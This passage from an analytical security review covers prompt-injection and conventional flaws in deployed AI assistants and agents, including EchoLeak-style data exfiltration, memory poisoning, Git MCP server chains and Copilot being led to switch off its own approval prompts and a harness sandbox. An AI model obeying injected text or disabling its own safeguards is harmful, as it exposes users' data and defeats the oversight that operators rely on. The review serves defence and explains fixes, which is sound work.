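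| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Five of the seven models failed at least one scenario, and their refusals did not correspond to how much harm a request could do. GPT-oss carried out the state change in all ten trials but never disclosed the user records. The scoring may partly explain this. Except in the blind scenario, an attack counted as successful only if the model made the request and repeated the result in its reply. A model that fetched the records but left them out of its reply would have scored zero.

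The ten trials in each scenario also ran in a single conversation, so each model could see its earlier answers. Claude Opus 4.6's refusals to probe ports shrank from long explanations to nearly single words as the trials went on. A model that complied once may likewise have kept complying because it could see that it had done so before. A score of ten out of ten is therefore closer to one observation than to ten, and the difference between nine and ten is not meaningful. The researchers did not refine their prompts against models that refused, so the two rows of zeros show resistance only to fairly simple attacks.

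The "hardened" version of TicketOracle differed only in its system prompt, which listed the permitted addresses and events and told the model to refuse anything else. These rules stopped every direct attack on every model. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian write that the list catches bad addresses "before the model's reasoning can act on them", but no software outside the model enforced it. The planted review exploited this with a claim that the list now included the administrative address. Llama 3.3 accepted the claim in all ten trials.

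Llama had failed only six times without the rules, and the paper concludes that the hardening amplified the attack. That conclusion is shaky because the researchers added the false announcement to the review for the hardened tests, so the attack changed along with the defence. But the result shows that a model can follow a sentence in a concert review despite a rule in its prompt. Qwen and DeepSeek R1 never obeyed the planted review, with or without the rules, although they obeyed nearly every direct request, so a model's response to hostile users is evidently a poor guide to how it will handle hostile content.

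The reliable fix is to have the application choose the address instead of the model. For example, the model gives the name of a concert, and the application looks it up in its own list and builds the address. A tool that must accept arbitrary addresses should convert each one to a standard form and reject internal destinations. It must also check redirects, because an external page can forward a request to an internal one. Network rules can block the same destinations even if the application's checks fail.

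TicketOracle's administrative service was also flawed. It required no login and deleted users in response to GET requests, which by web convention should only read data. The assistant's tool could send only GET requests, so it could not have deleted users if the service had followed this convention.

XML external entity injection (XXE) can also make a server fetch internal addresses. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an untested scenario in which a chatbot writes XML for an old back-end system and includes a hostile external reference because a user asked for it. Turning off external references in the parser prevents the attack, regardless of which model writes the document.

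### A vendor's report on a shopping assistant

TicketOracle was deliberately built without address checks, so its results cannot show how common the flaw is in real agents. Public records do contain real cases, including the two in MITRE's catalogue mentioned earlier.

In July 2026 the vendor Rein Security made much larger claims about an unnamed retailer's shopping assistant. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain*, which summarises the vendor's account, the researchers started with a product-comparison feature that could retrieve external web pages, which let them feed their own text to the model. They then found that the app's search field had weaker filtering than its chat window. The assistant disclosed parts of its prompt and information about its tools, and Rein says a further payload ran code in the assistant's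 backend.

If that is right, the chain began with a fetched page and ended in the kind of code execution that the previous section covered. The fifth stage looks like a separate discovery. Rein found Google Maps keys in the mobile app's traffic, which it had decrypted while testing the app in an emulator.

The account is hard to check because Rein withheld the retailer's name for legal reasons. Rein says the flaws were still open on 16 July, four months after it reported them. It also set out to show that products which only inspect prompts and replies are insufficient. The difference between the search field and the chat window is probably the most useful detail for other developers, because they can easily look for the same gap in their own applications.

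### Records that belong to someone else

A chatbot that looks up orders may pass the database an order number that belongs to another customer. In the shop chatbot case mentioned earlier, which Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian take from a November 2025 blog post, the model extracted the number from a visitor's message and called a function that searched by that number alone. The replies included other customers' email addresses and full shipping details. Order numbers had a fixed prefix and six digits, which allowed at most a million combinations, and visitors could try as many as they liked.

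This is an insecure direct object reference (IDOR), and an ordinary web form that called the same function would have leaked the same data. The chatbot mainly made the attack easier, because a visitor could ask about several orders at once in plain language.

Tenable (2026), a security company, reports the same failure in Yuma AI's Chat AI, a chatbot that several online shops have built into their websites. Anyone who gave the chatbot a customer's email address or an order number could find out what had been bought and the shipping address, without logging in. Tenable's advisory lists no known solution.

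Shops may skip the login because many customers order as guests. But an email address is not a secret, and an attacker may be able to guess a predictable order number. A shop could instead send a one-time code to the email address on the order and require the customer to enter it before the assistant reveals anything.

For customers who do log in, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the application search only the current user's records. The application has to take the user's identity from the login session. If the identity is an argument in the tool call, an attacker can persuade the model to fill in another user's.

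Two security firms describe similar failures from their own work. Praetorian found that a user could bypass authorisation in a company's internal assistant without sophisticated injection, because one parameter between the application and its AI backend was misconfigured. AppSec Labs tested a customer chatbot that responded to a message by calling an administrative function to export all users. It also tried to fetch an address in the company's internal payments system, the weakness that TicketOracle was built to study. A customer-facing assistant does not need such an export function, and removing it would be safer than relying on the model not to call it.

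### Replies that run in someone's browser

The DeepSeek flaw introduced earlier was an example of cross-site scripting (XSS). Johann Rehberger found it by asking the chatbot for a list of well-known XSS test strings, according to his account, Embrace The Red's *DeepSeek AI*. The chat page treated the reply as page code, and one of the strings the model had written ran in his browser.

A script in the attacker's own browser harms nobody else, so Rehberger looked for a way to reach another user. DeepSeek let people upload documents for analysis. If a victim uploaded an attacker's file, the model could follow the instructions in it and include the script in its reply, which would then run in the victim's browser. The script could read the token that identified the logged-in user, because DeepSeek kept it in browser storage accessible to scripts. This token alone was enough to take over the account.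 Rehberger's demonstration displayed the token on the screen without sending it anywhere. DeepSeek fixed the flaw a day after exchanging messages with him.

The security firm Quarkslab used the same type of flaw to take over a whole platform during a red-team exercise, an authorised attack on a customer's live system. To protect the customer, it demonstrated the chain on a replica presented as a fictional medical assistant. The replica uses a substitute model because the original model is no longer available.

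Using a low-privileged account, Quarkslab's team got the model to include a script in a reply within their own conversation, and the page ran it. The script could read the session token because the token's cookie lacked the setting that hides it from scripts. Conversations had predictable web addresses, and the server never checked whether the person opening a conversation owned it. The team could therefore send the address to another user, whose browser would run the script and expose that user's token. If an administrator clicked the link once, the team could take full control of the platform.

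Quarkslab's team injected a prompt into their own conversation with the assistant and used the model to place a script on a site that an administrator trusted. The administrator did not have to ask the assistant anything. Training the model to distrust documents and web pages would not have helped, because the injected prompt came from the user.

Quarkslab mainly recommends validating and encoding every reply, so that the browser displays any markup as text. The other repairs are weaker on their own. Hiding the cookie protects the token, but a script in an administrator's page can still act as the administrator. An ownership check would stop most people from opening the conversation, but not an administrator who is entitled to review flagged conversations. Quarkslab also recommends a strict content security policy, which restricts the scripts, images and other content that the browser may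 load on a page.

In *How I Made an AI Steal Session Tokens for Me*, the researcher ferreiraklet describes a similar attack on an unnamed company that did not require users to click a link. The chat displayed the assistant's replies unsafely, and a separate service lacked an access check. Together, these flaws let an attacker steal users' session tokens when they opened the chat and asked a normal question.

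Eurostar's chatbot had comparable weaknesses but exposed much less. According to TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats*, the security firm Pen Test Partners found that scripts could run in the chat and that the system did not properly verify conversation identifiers. The system also validated only the most recent messages, so an attacker could insert instructions into older ones. Eurostar had not connected the chatbot to its customer database, so there was no direct risk of leaking that data.

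### EchoLeak and the permitted domain

A model's reply can leak data without running a script, because browsers load images automatically. The browser sends the image's full address to the server that hosts it, including any private data the model has written into that address. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) used this to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails, files and chats.

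*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is an account by the Aim Security team that discovered the vulnerability. Outsiders cannot use a company's Copilot, but they can email an employee. The researchers wrote an email that covered many office topics, so that Copilot was likely to retrieve it when the employee asked about one of them. The email included instructions to put the most sensitive information available into the address of an image. Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts missed the email because it read like a message to the employee.

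Two conventional safeguards should still have stopped the data from leaving. Copilot removed links to outside websites from its replies, but the filter missed some of the link formats that the replies' formatting language allows. The page's content security policy permitted images only from listed domains, most of them Microsoft's. One of these, a Microsoft Teams domain, hosted a service that would fetch any address passed to it. The browser requested the image from Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams forwarded the request, with the stolen data in it, to the attacker's server.

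The conventional flaw at the end of the chain is in the Teams service, and Reddy and Gujral (2025) classify this step as SSRF in *EchoLeak*. The attacker in TicketOracle used a trusted server to get in, whereas here the attacker needed one to send out data that Copilot already had.

A list of permitted domains is only as strict as the most permissive service on any of them. Aim's researchers had already found another such service, on SharePoint, but the victim would have had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. The Teams service did not require this. Fixing Teams alone would still have left a version of the attack that works when the employee clicks a link in the reply. A complete link filter would have stopped both versions.

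Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the details became public on 11 June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated its severity 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft said it knew of no exploitation against customers.

Ravia describes EchoLeak as the first data-stealing prompt injection attack on a widely used AI product that did not depend on specific user behaviour; the employee only had to use Copilot in the normal way. This claim is more convincing than Reddy and Gujral's broader one. They overstate the change when they call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system and describe earlier attacks as largely theoretical. Willison wrote at the time that the same pattern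 had already appeared in a dozen products, and *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot attack from February 2024 that hid inbox data in a link and needed the user to click it. EchoLeak was also a researchers' demonstration, so it cannot mark a move from theory to real breaches.

A year later the security company Varonis found a related chain, SearchLeak, in Copilot's Enterprise Search. According to Varonis's description, which the Cloud Security Alliance published, the victim clicked a link and Copilot treated text in its address as an instruction, a race condition let HTML from Copilot's reply take effect, and an SSRF flaw was then used to send the data out. The Hacker News (2026) describes the SSRF flaw and the race condition as old types of bug that prompt injection makes "reachable again".

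ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* advises administrators to look for abnormal connections to Bing's image endpoints. Bing was on the list of permitted domains that Ravia published in 2025, so fixing the Teams route seems to have left a similar one open elsewhere. Microsoft has since fixed SearchLeak on its servers, and ThaiCERT knew of no active exploitation.

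Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports a disagreement over the severity of SearchLeak, CVE-2026-42824. Varonis calls it critical, but Microsoft scored it 6.5 because the victim has to act. The National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, judging that it needs no user interaction. Microsoft is right that the victim has to click a link, but it isn't hard to get one click on a link that doesn't look suspicious.

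*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. An attacker hid instructions in an email, telling the agent to find private data in the user's Gmail account and visit a web address containing that data. The attack needed no flawed proxy or link filter because the agent could already browse the web, and its browsing tool worked as intended. The request came from the service's own servers, so an employer monitoring its own computers might not have seen it. Researchers reported the attack in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August.

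### Forged requests and an agent's memory

Some assistants keep notes about a user in memory and add them to later prompts. An attacker might be able to write to that memory through cross-site request forgery (CSRF).

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a scenario in which a hostile page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request to the address where the assistant saves memories. The browser automatically attaches the user's login cookie, and if the server checks only the cookie, it stores the attacker's note as a memory.

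One example is a note that lists the attacker's digital wallet as an institution's verified payment account. When the user later asks for payment instructions, the model retrieves the note and may pass on the attacker's details. The note contains a false claim but no instruction, so a filter that looks for injected commands would have little to find.

A CSRF token or a check on which site sent the request prevents the forged write. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also recommend asking the user to confirm important changes to memory and recording where each entry came from. A memory entry should not be able to override the rules for payments, even if the user approved it.

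This scenario draws on reporting about memory attacks against AI browsers. The paper does not test it or show that it works on a real product.

*ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* reports that the security firm Radware bypassed the fix for ShadowLeak with a revised attack, ZombieAgent, which planted entries in ChatGPT's long-term memory. The attack apparently planted them through injected text rather than a forged browser request.

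A forged user action also worked against Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Manifold Security found that the assistant waits for a click before it runs one of nine built-in tasks, but does not check that a person made the click (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). Another browser extension could fake the click and make the assistant read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. With the "Act without asking" setting on, the assistant did this silently. The attacker needs an extension in the victim's browser, which is harder to arrange than a visit to a web page. But as in the CSRF scenario, the software assumes the user made the request without verifying it.

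## Chains through several tools

Most of the chains described so far relied on a single flawed tool. But an agent usually has several tools, and one may write a file or record that another later reads and acts on. Cyata, the company that found the LangChain flaw, also found three flaws in Anthropic's MCP server for Git. Each was fairly limited by itself, but if the agent also had a tool that could write files, an attacker could use them to run code on the user's machine.

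### Three flaws in a Git server

Git records the history of a project's files in a folder called a repository. Anthropic's mcp-server-git lets an agent use Git, for instance to compare versions of a file or save changes. A user can start the server with a setting that names one repository, and would reasonably expect the agent to stay inside it.

According to Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, the server never compared that setting with the path in a tool call, so it opened whichever repository the model named. MITRE's *CVE-2025-68145* describes the effect as access to other repositories that the server process could reach. The leak is limited because many folders an attacker would like to read, such as the one holding a user's login keys, are not repositories.

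The server's `git_init` tool removed this limit. It creates new repositories and accepted any path, according to *CVE-2025-68143* (2025), a record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. An extra repository does little harm by itself, but it lets the server's other tools work on that folder. Injected text could therefore get the model to turn a private folder into a repository and read the files into its context. Cyata found that ordinary Git operations could then also delete files from the folder.

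The flaws let an attacker read a file into the model's context, but Cyata points out that they gave no direct way to send the data out. The attacker would have needed another route, such as the image URLs used in EchoLeak.

The remaining flaw, CVE-2025-68144, was in the tool that compares versions. The server passed the model's argument straight to Git's command line, and Git treated some values as options instead of version names. One option writes the comparison to a file, so an attacker could overwrite files, usually leaving them empty. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) adds that the tool for switching between versions had the same weakness. This argument injection gave an attacker less power than the command injection in aws-mcp-server, because Git was still the only program that ran.

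| Flaw | What the server failed to check | Effect by itself | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68145 | Whether a requested path was inside the configured repository | Access to other repositories | Compare the two paths before any Git operation |
| CVE-2025-68143 | Where `git_init` created a repository | New repositories in any folder the server could reach | Remove the tool |
| CVE-2025-68144 | Whether an argument was a version or an option | Overwritten files | Reject arguments that look like options, and confirm that the rest name real versions |

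### Why a file-writing tool made it worse

None of these flaws runs an attacker's code. But a repository's configuration can name commands for Git to run during routine operations, so anyone who can write to it can choose those commands. The Git server had no tool for writing chosen text to a file, but Anthropic's filesystem MCP server had one, as did AI code editors such as Cursor.

Cyata's researchers created a Git repository in a folder where the file-writing tool could write. They used that tool to write the repository's configuration file, and a normal Git operation then ran their program. The file-writing tool and Git both behaved as they do for honest users, but the attack worked because Git treated an attacker's text as settings chosen by the repository's owner.

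The researchers' first attempt failed because the file-writing tools could not mark a file as executable. They then found a Git feature that runs a configured command without needing execute permission. The safeguard was sensible for a tool that only writes files, but it could not cover every other program that might treat those files as instructions.

Cyata says the flaws work "on any configuration out of the box". This is true of reading and deleting files, but code execution also required a way to write files. Cyata says most setups had one at the time, though it gives no count and notes that some of these ways to write files are now more restricted. Arghire, in *Anthropic MCP Server Flaws Lead to Code Execution, Data Exposure*, repeats the "any configuration" claim for all the effects, including code execution.

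The history of the reports suggests that such flaws are easy to underrate. Cyata reported the unchecked path and the `git_init` problem to Anthropic on 24 June 2025. A day later the report was closed as "informative", a label for findings that need no immediate action. The researchers kept looking for a more direct impact and sent a second report on 6 July, with the argument injection and the route to code execution. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July and accepted it in September. Because the second report contained both a new flaw and the combination, it is impossible to tell which changed the decision.

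The severity scores are similarly limited because they rate each flaw separately. INCIBE gives the `git_init` flaw 6.5, a medium rating, and GitLab gives the argument injection 7.1, with no effect on confidentiality. An operator who patches in order of score would not learn from these ratings that combining the flaws could allow code execution.

The maintainers removed `git_init` because the server is only meant to work on existing repositories. INCIBE lists 2025.9.25 as the first version without it, so this fix seems to have come out about three months before the other two. MITRE lists the path check fix under version 2025.12.17, while GitLab lists it under 2025.12.18. Version 2025.12.18 or later is the safe choice because it contains all three fixes.

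The new path check follows symbolic links, which are folder entries that point to another location, before it compares the two locations. Otherwise, a link inside the permitted repository could lead outside it. Cyata also advises users to review which MCP servers they run together, because combining Git and file access gives an attacker more capabilities to exploit.

### A file-transfer function outside the container

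CVE-2026-25592, the second Semantic Kernel flaw that Microsoft's researchers disclosed, was in a feature designed to make agents safer. The SessionsPythonPlugin plugin lets an agent run Python code in Microsoft's cloud, in an isolated container with its own files. The agent runs on a different machine, the host. Code in the container cannot touch the host's files, so even a malicious program should do little damage.

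Files still have to move in and out of the container, so the plugin has helper functions that run on the host. Developers were supposed to call the download function from their own code, but in the framework's .NET version it was accidentally marked as a tool the model could call. The model could then choose all the function's parameters, including where on the host to save the file, and nothing checked that location.

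Microsoft describes an attack that used two tools. Injected text first made the model create a malicious script inside the container, where it could not harm the host. It then made the model download the script to a folder from which Windows starts programs automatically. The script ran on the host the next time the user signed in.

The container's isolation never failed. The container could have passed a test that tried to break out from the inside, because the way out was a function outside the container. The security boundary therefore depended on both the container and every tool that could carry something across it.

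The attack had several conditions:

- the agent used the .NET version of Semantic Kernel before 1.71.0, with this plugin;
- the attacker could get text into the model's prompt;
- the agent's process could write to a folder where the file would do harm.

Microsoft's test for whether an agent is vulnerable is based only on the version. This is cautious, but it will count some agents that never used the plugin as vulnerable.

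MITRE's *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026) gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10, while INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25592* gives 9.9. MITRE's record also lists the attack as requiring no user interaction. Writing the file requires none, but the code in Microsoft's example did not run until somebody signed in. A US government assessment added to the record on 9 February 2026, three days after publication, lists no exploitation.

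Microsoft fixed this mainly by removing the marking, so the framework no longer offers the function to the model. Microsoft says this change alone breaks the chain. For developers who call the function themselves, it also added a check that converts the path to a standard form and compares it with a list of permitted folders. Anyone who can't upgrade can add a filter that checks the arguments of each transfer the same way.

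MITRE classifies the flaw as path traversal. The code did lack a path check, but this mattered mainly because the model could now call the code. Like Hardy's compiler, the code became dangerous when its circumstances changed. An audit of an agent should therefore start from the list of tools the model receives, which may differ from the one the developers intended.

The upload function had the reverse problem in both the Python and .NET versions. It accepted any path on the host, so injected text could make the model copy private keys into the container. The container's network access would determine whether the keys could leave it. Microsoft describes the new upload protection as opt-in, so developers have to switch it on.

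### Whose authority the attacker gains

Privilege escalation means obtaining permissions that nobody granted. With an agent, it usually happens when the author of untrusted text gains the permissions of the agent's user, the service account the agent runs under (an account for a program instead of a person), or a second agent. The Git server is an example of the first kind, because it ran with the developer's permissions and could act for whoever wrote a file in a downloaded project.

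*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the confused deputy using R, the set of permitted (party, resource) pairs. An agent that accesses a target for a user is a confused deputy if (user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R. In the paper's example, an employee who may not open the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The agent may open the database, and it uses its own permissions to answer.

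This definition fits the shop chatbots that disclosed other people's orders, but not most indirect prompt injection, because the user is often allowed to see the data. For example, an employee whose Copilot leaks an email was allowed to read it. The stranger who wrote the injected text was not, so a definition that covers both situations has to compare the agent's permissions with those of the text's author. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses a looser definition: "the agent is authorized; the use is not intended." That covers more attacks, but software can't easily check what somebody intended.

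Service accounts tend to make escalation worse because many agents may share the same broad permissions. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an attack on Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents, which the security company Zenity published in October 2026. Anyone able to chat with one public agent could obtain its cloud credentials with a single message. Those credentials gave access to every AgentCore agent in the same account and region, including source code, private conversations, memory and stored keys.

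Only the first step involved a model. Cornelißen notes that the rest is a pattern cloud teams have known for years. Amazon does not consider this a vulnerability, but made the first step harder in February and, according to Zenity, narrowed the default permissions between June and the end of September.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had found a similar problem in AgentCore's starter toolkit. The toolkit automatically created permissions that applied to the whole account instead of to one agent's resources. People who choose a quick-start tool will probably keep its default permissions, even though Amazon lets them set narrower ones.

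Google's Vertex AI Agent Engine also had default permissions that were too broad. Unit 42 showed that an attacker who compromised one agent there could get privileged access to a customer's data and to restricted source code in a Google-owned project. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* reports a complete attack from outside, in which the attackers started with text in a public GitHub issue and gained editing rights over a Google Cloud project by using a leaked credentials file and a faulty list of allowed tools.

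A second agent can add authority that the first one lacked. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text that requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without telling it that the job was read-only. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment service accepts the request.

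The payment service cannot detect the attack by checking who is calling, because the caller is genuine. *Delegation Without Trust* therefore requires that each agent's authority be cryptographically traceable to a person's grant. In the invoice example, such a record would show that the user had authorised only a summary. It would help less if the user had asked the agent to pay invoices, because the injected payment would then fall within the same grant.

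Agents have also attacked other agents outside worked examples. *«Агент против агента»* (Antipov, August 2026) reports that one AI bot deceived another and nearly compromised a Google code repository, and describes this as the first attack in which one agent recruited another.

### An attack on Google's agents without prompt injection

News reports about hijacked agents can make unrelated flaws look like prompt injection. A July 2026 report on Dialogflow CX, Google's platform for customer-service chatbots, described an attack that required permission to edit an existing agent but no prompt injection. The attacker would have been a malicious employee or someone who had taken over a developer's account (The Hacker News, 2026).

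Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) describes an attack on Dialogflow, which let developers add their own Python to an agent in units called Code Blocks. Google ran this code in one environment shared by all agents with Code Blocks in the same cloud project. That environment contained the file that ran every Code Block, and any Code Block could overwrite it.

Someone allowed to edit one agent could therefore replace the shared file and affect all the others. The replacement could read the agents' conversations, send the conversations to an outside server and make the agents ask users for passwords. The attacker could then restore the original Code Block in the console while the altered file kept running unseen. Google's customer logs did not record the change.

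This is still privilege escalation. An administrator could restrict the edit permission to a single agent, but that restriction did not hold in the shared environment. The permission also allowed more than its name suggested, because anyone who could edit an agent's playbook, the description of how it should conduct a conversation, could also run Python.

The attack did not require manipulating a model, so the statement in Varonis's summary that attackers can "work around AI guardrails" is misleading here. Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) led with what attackers could have done to customers. Those consequences were serious, but a company that bought a prompt filter in response would have gained no protection. It needed to limit who could edit agents, and Google needed to separate the agents from one another.

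Varonis reported two more weaknesses in the same environment. Code Blocks could contact any address on the internet, even where the customer had set up a perimeter to stop data from leaving. They could also get credentials from the cloud's metadata address, but those credentials had few permissions, so the immediate danger was small.

Google received the report in November 2025, issued a first fix in April 2026 and finished the repair in June. The flaw has no CVE number, and neither company knows of any exploitation. Customers who used Code Blocks before the fix can search their records for unexpected playbook updates. An attacker could have removed a malicious Code Block after using it, so not finding one is only weak evidence that no attack occurred.

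### What a tool-by-tool review misses

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) studies flaws in which data has to pass through more than one tool before it does harm. In the main example, a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, saves it as a file and runs the file. Each step is a reasonable part of the job, but together they lead the agent to run a stranger's code. The researchers' testing tool confirmed 365 flaws in popular open-source agents, 302 of which needed more than one tool.

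They distinguish two kinds of dependency between tools. In a direct dependency, one tool's output becomes the next tool's argument, as when a search returns an address and a download tool fetches it. In an indirect dependency, one tool stores data that another retrieves later. The data may be stored in a file, a database record, a cache or the index that an agent searches for relevant documents.

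Indirect dependencies are harder for a reviewer to see because the two tools may never call each other. The code that writes a file, for example, need not mention the program that will read it. A reviewer of conventional software can usually follow a fixed sequence of function calls, but an agent's model chooses tools as it works and may use a different sequence for the same request.

Reviewing individual tools is still worthwhile. Cyata found the first problems in the Git server by reading its code, and a careful reviewer could have noticed the unchecked path in Semantic Kernel's download function. In those cases, the hard part was judging how much the missing checks mattered. In the patch example, there may be no missing check to find, because a tool for running files is supposed to run files. The flaw is only in giving the same agent all four tools without a barrier between the download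 and the execution.

Permission lists can be misleading in the same way. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes an older problem on Android, where two apps can collude by combining their permissions to do something neither could do alone. The Git and filesystem servers were not designed to collude, and the injected text only had to make the model call them in a useful order. Neither server offered a tool for running arbitrary programs, so adding up their listed abilities would not have revealed that code execution was possible.

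An agent's memory is another store that can connect two tools. Zenity demonstrated this on an AgentCore agent connected to a company's customer database. A malicious MCP server returned text that planted instructions in the agent's long-term memory. In later interactions, the agent encrypted the new sales leads it wrote to the database, which made them useless to the company. The database tool wrote whatever the agent gave it, and a log of those later conversations might contain no hostile message from outside.

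Zenity's attacker also updated the malicious server after the agent had started using it, so a review at installation would have examined an earlier version. Checking what enters memory would have been more likely to stop the attack.

For a chain like the one in the patch example, Wu and colleagues say developers need to know the whole path to choose where to break it. Developers can check the content when it first enters from outside, or check the argument at the dangerous operation. Checking at the operation is usually safer if several tools can write to the same store, because a check on one tool doesn't cover the others. For instance, a tool that runs files could refuse any file that came from the internet until the user approves it. The application would then have to keep a record of where the file came from, even after the agent has saved it under a new name.

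## Coding agents and build pipelines

Many files in a software project control other programs. Some configure the editor, and others list the packages to download or the commands to run before a release. A coding agent can change most of them because it is built to edit project files. Injected text can therefore make the agent write instructions that another program later carries out, as Git did in the chain that Cyata built around Anthropic's Git server.

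### Strangers' text and valuable credentials

To be useful, a coding agent has to read text written by people the developer may not know. Anyone with an account can usually open an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed code change) on a public GitHub repository. Most projects also depend on packages whose maintainers the developer has never met. The agent often reads all this with access to a shell and the developer's own login keys.

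Plug-ins add to the exposure. According to Red Hat (2026), plug-in components for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, run without a sandbox and with all of the user's permissions. The components can also call one another. A skill (a packaged set of instructions for the agent) may invoke a command, which calls a script, which contacts an MCP server, even though the user approved only the installation.

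A build pipeline, the set of automated jobs that test and publish a project, can be an even better target than a developer's laptop. Red Hat notes that these jobs often have access to deployment keys, cloud secrets, or a token that can change the repository. An attacker who controls a project's releases can also reach everyone who installs the next version.

### How Copilot could switch off its own approval prompts

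Johann Rehberger, who found the DeepSeek flaw, was testing GitHub Copilot's agent mode in Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, when he noticed that it could create and change project files without asking. According to his account, Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, the agent saved the changes to disk before the developer had reviewed them.

VS Code keeps some of its settings in a file inside the project folder. One experimental setting, present in the ordinary version of the editor, turned off all of Copilot's requests for confirmation. Injected text could make Copilot add that setting to the file. It took effect immediately, so Copilot could then run shell commands without asking. Rehberger planted instructions in a source file and got Copilot to open the calculator on the developer's machine. He says the attack worked on Windows, macOS and Linux, and that the instructions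 could also have come from a web page, an issue or the output of an MCP server.

Both tools worked as designed. The file-writing tool changed a file in a folder where it had permission to write, and the shell tool followed the settings in force. The mistake was storing the setting that controlled the approval step where the agent could edit it, because an approval step can't reliably restrain an agent that can turn it off.

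The attack also depended on the model following the injected instructions. Rehberger tried hiding them in invisible characters, which worked several times but not reliably. Models often refused, and VS Code usually displayed a warning about the characters. Visible instructions worked better. The Stack reports that GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin tested injection against Copilot Chat and found Claude Sonnet 4 the most resistant model, though he could still trick it reliably. That model is now old, so the result is weak evidence of how current ones would respond.

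Rehberger reported the flaw, CVE-2025-53773, on 29 June 2025. Microsoft was already tracking it and released a fix in August. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security and the researcher Ari Marzouk had found it independently, which suggests that it was not very hard to find. A US government assessment in MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773*, dated 13 August 2025, lists no exploitation and rates the potential technical impact as total but the attack as not automatable. Rehberger, however, argues that a hijacked agent could plant the same instructions in other projects and so spread like a virus, though he demonstrated control of only one developer's machine.

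The public record could mislead an administrator looking for vulnerable software. Rehberger demonstrated the attack in VS Code, but the list of affected products that GCVE reproduces gives a different product, Visual Studio 2022, from version 17.14.0 up to but not including 17.14.12.

Protecting one settings file would not have been enough. Rehberger found that Copilot could also write to a file that defines tasks for the editor to run, or add a malicious MCP server to the project. Many developers use several agents in the same folder, so one agent could rewrite the rules for another. A list of forbidden files would have the same weakness as Semantic Kernel's list of forbidden names, since it would have to include every file that can change how some program behaves. Rehberger would prefer a person to approve each edit. This covers files that nobody has thought of, but a developer who gives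 an agent a long job may not want to read every change.

The pattern still appeared a year later. The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026) describes how an attacker's text could lead agents running in DeepSeek's harness to turn off the sandbox that restricted their file access, without anyone's approval. Versions 0.1.2-alpha.2 and later fix the flaw.

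### IDEsaster and the features of the editor

In December 2025, Marzouk published IDEsaster, the results of six months of testing AI coding tools. An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor with built-in tools for running and checking programs. The Hacker News reports that he found more than 30 flaws, 24 of which had CVE numbers. Several of his attack chains worked on every AI editor he tested.

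His explanation is that the makers of these products left the underlying editor out of their threat model. They treated its features as "inherently safe" because the features had existed for years without causing trouble. That was mostly reasonable when only a developer could trigger them, but an agent can trigger the same features after reading a stranger's text.

In each chain, injected text took control of the model, the agent made a tool call that needed no approval, and a normal editor feature then leaked data or ran a program. Marzouk's main examples fall into the groups below.

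| What the editor normally does | What an attacker gained | Products with a CVE | Products without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads the description of a data file's format from an address given in the file | Private data, sent out as part of the download request | Cursor (CVE-2025-49150), Roo Code (CVE-2025-53097), JetBrains Junie (CVE-2025-58335) | GitHub Copilot, Kiro.dev, Claude Code |
| Runs a helper program whose location is in the project's settings | Code execution | GitHub Copilot (CVE-2025-53773), Cursor (CVE-2025-54130), Roo Code (CVE-2025-53536), Zed (CVE-2025-55012) | Claude Code |
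| Reads settings for a project made up of several folders | Code execution | GitHub Copilot (CVE-2025-64660), Cursor (CVE-2025-61590), Roo Code (CVE-2025-58372) | |

The data leaks as it does in EchoLeak, except that the editor requests a format description instead of an image. The model writes the web address, and the user never sees the request.

Both routes to code execution require the agent to be able to write files without approval. This condition was easy to meet because the products allowed such writes by default for files inside the open project. The new settings took effect without the developer having to reopen the project.

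The Hacker News distinguishes IDEsaster, which uses features of the editor, from earlier attacks, which changed the agent's own configuration. The difference is real, but CVE-2025-53773 covers both kinds of attack. It covers Rehberger's attack, which turned off Copilot's approval prompts, and Marzouk also lists it for an attack that points the editor at a malicious program. Both attacks begin with the agent editing the project's settings, so requiring approval for such edits would interfere with both.

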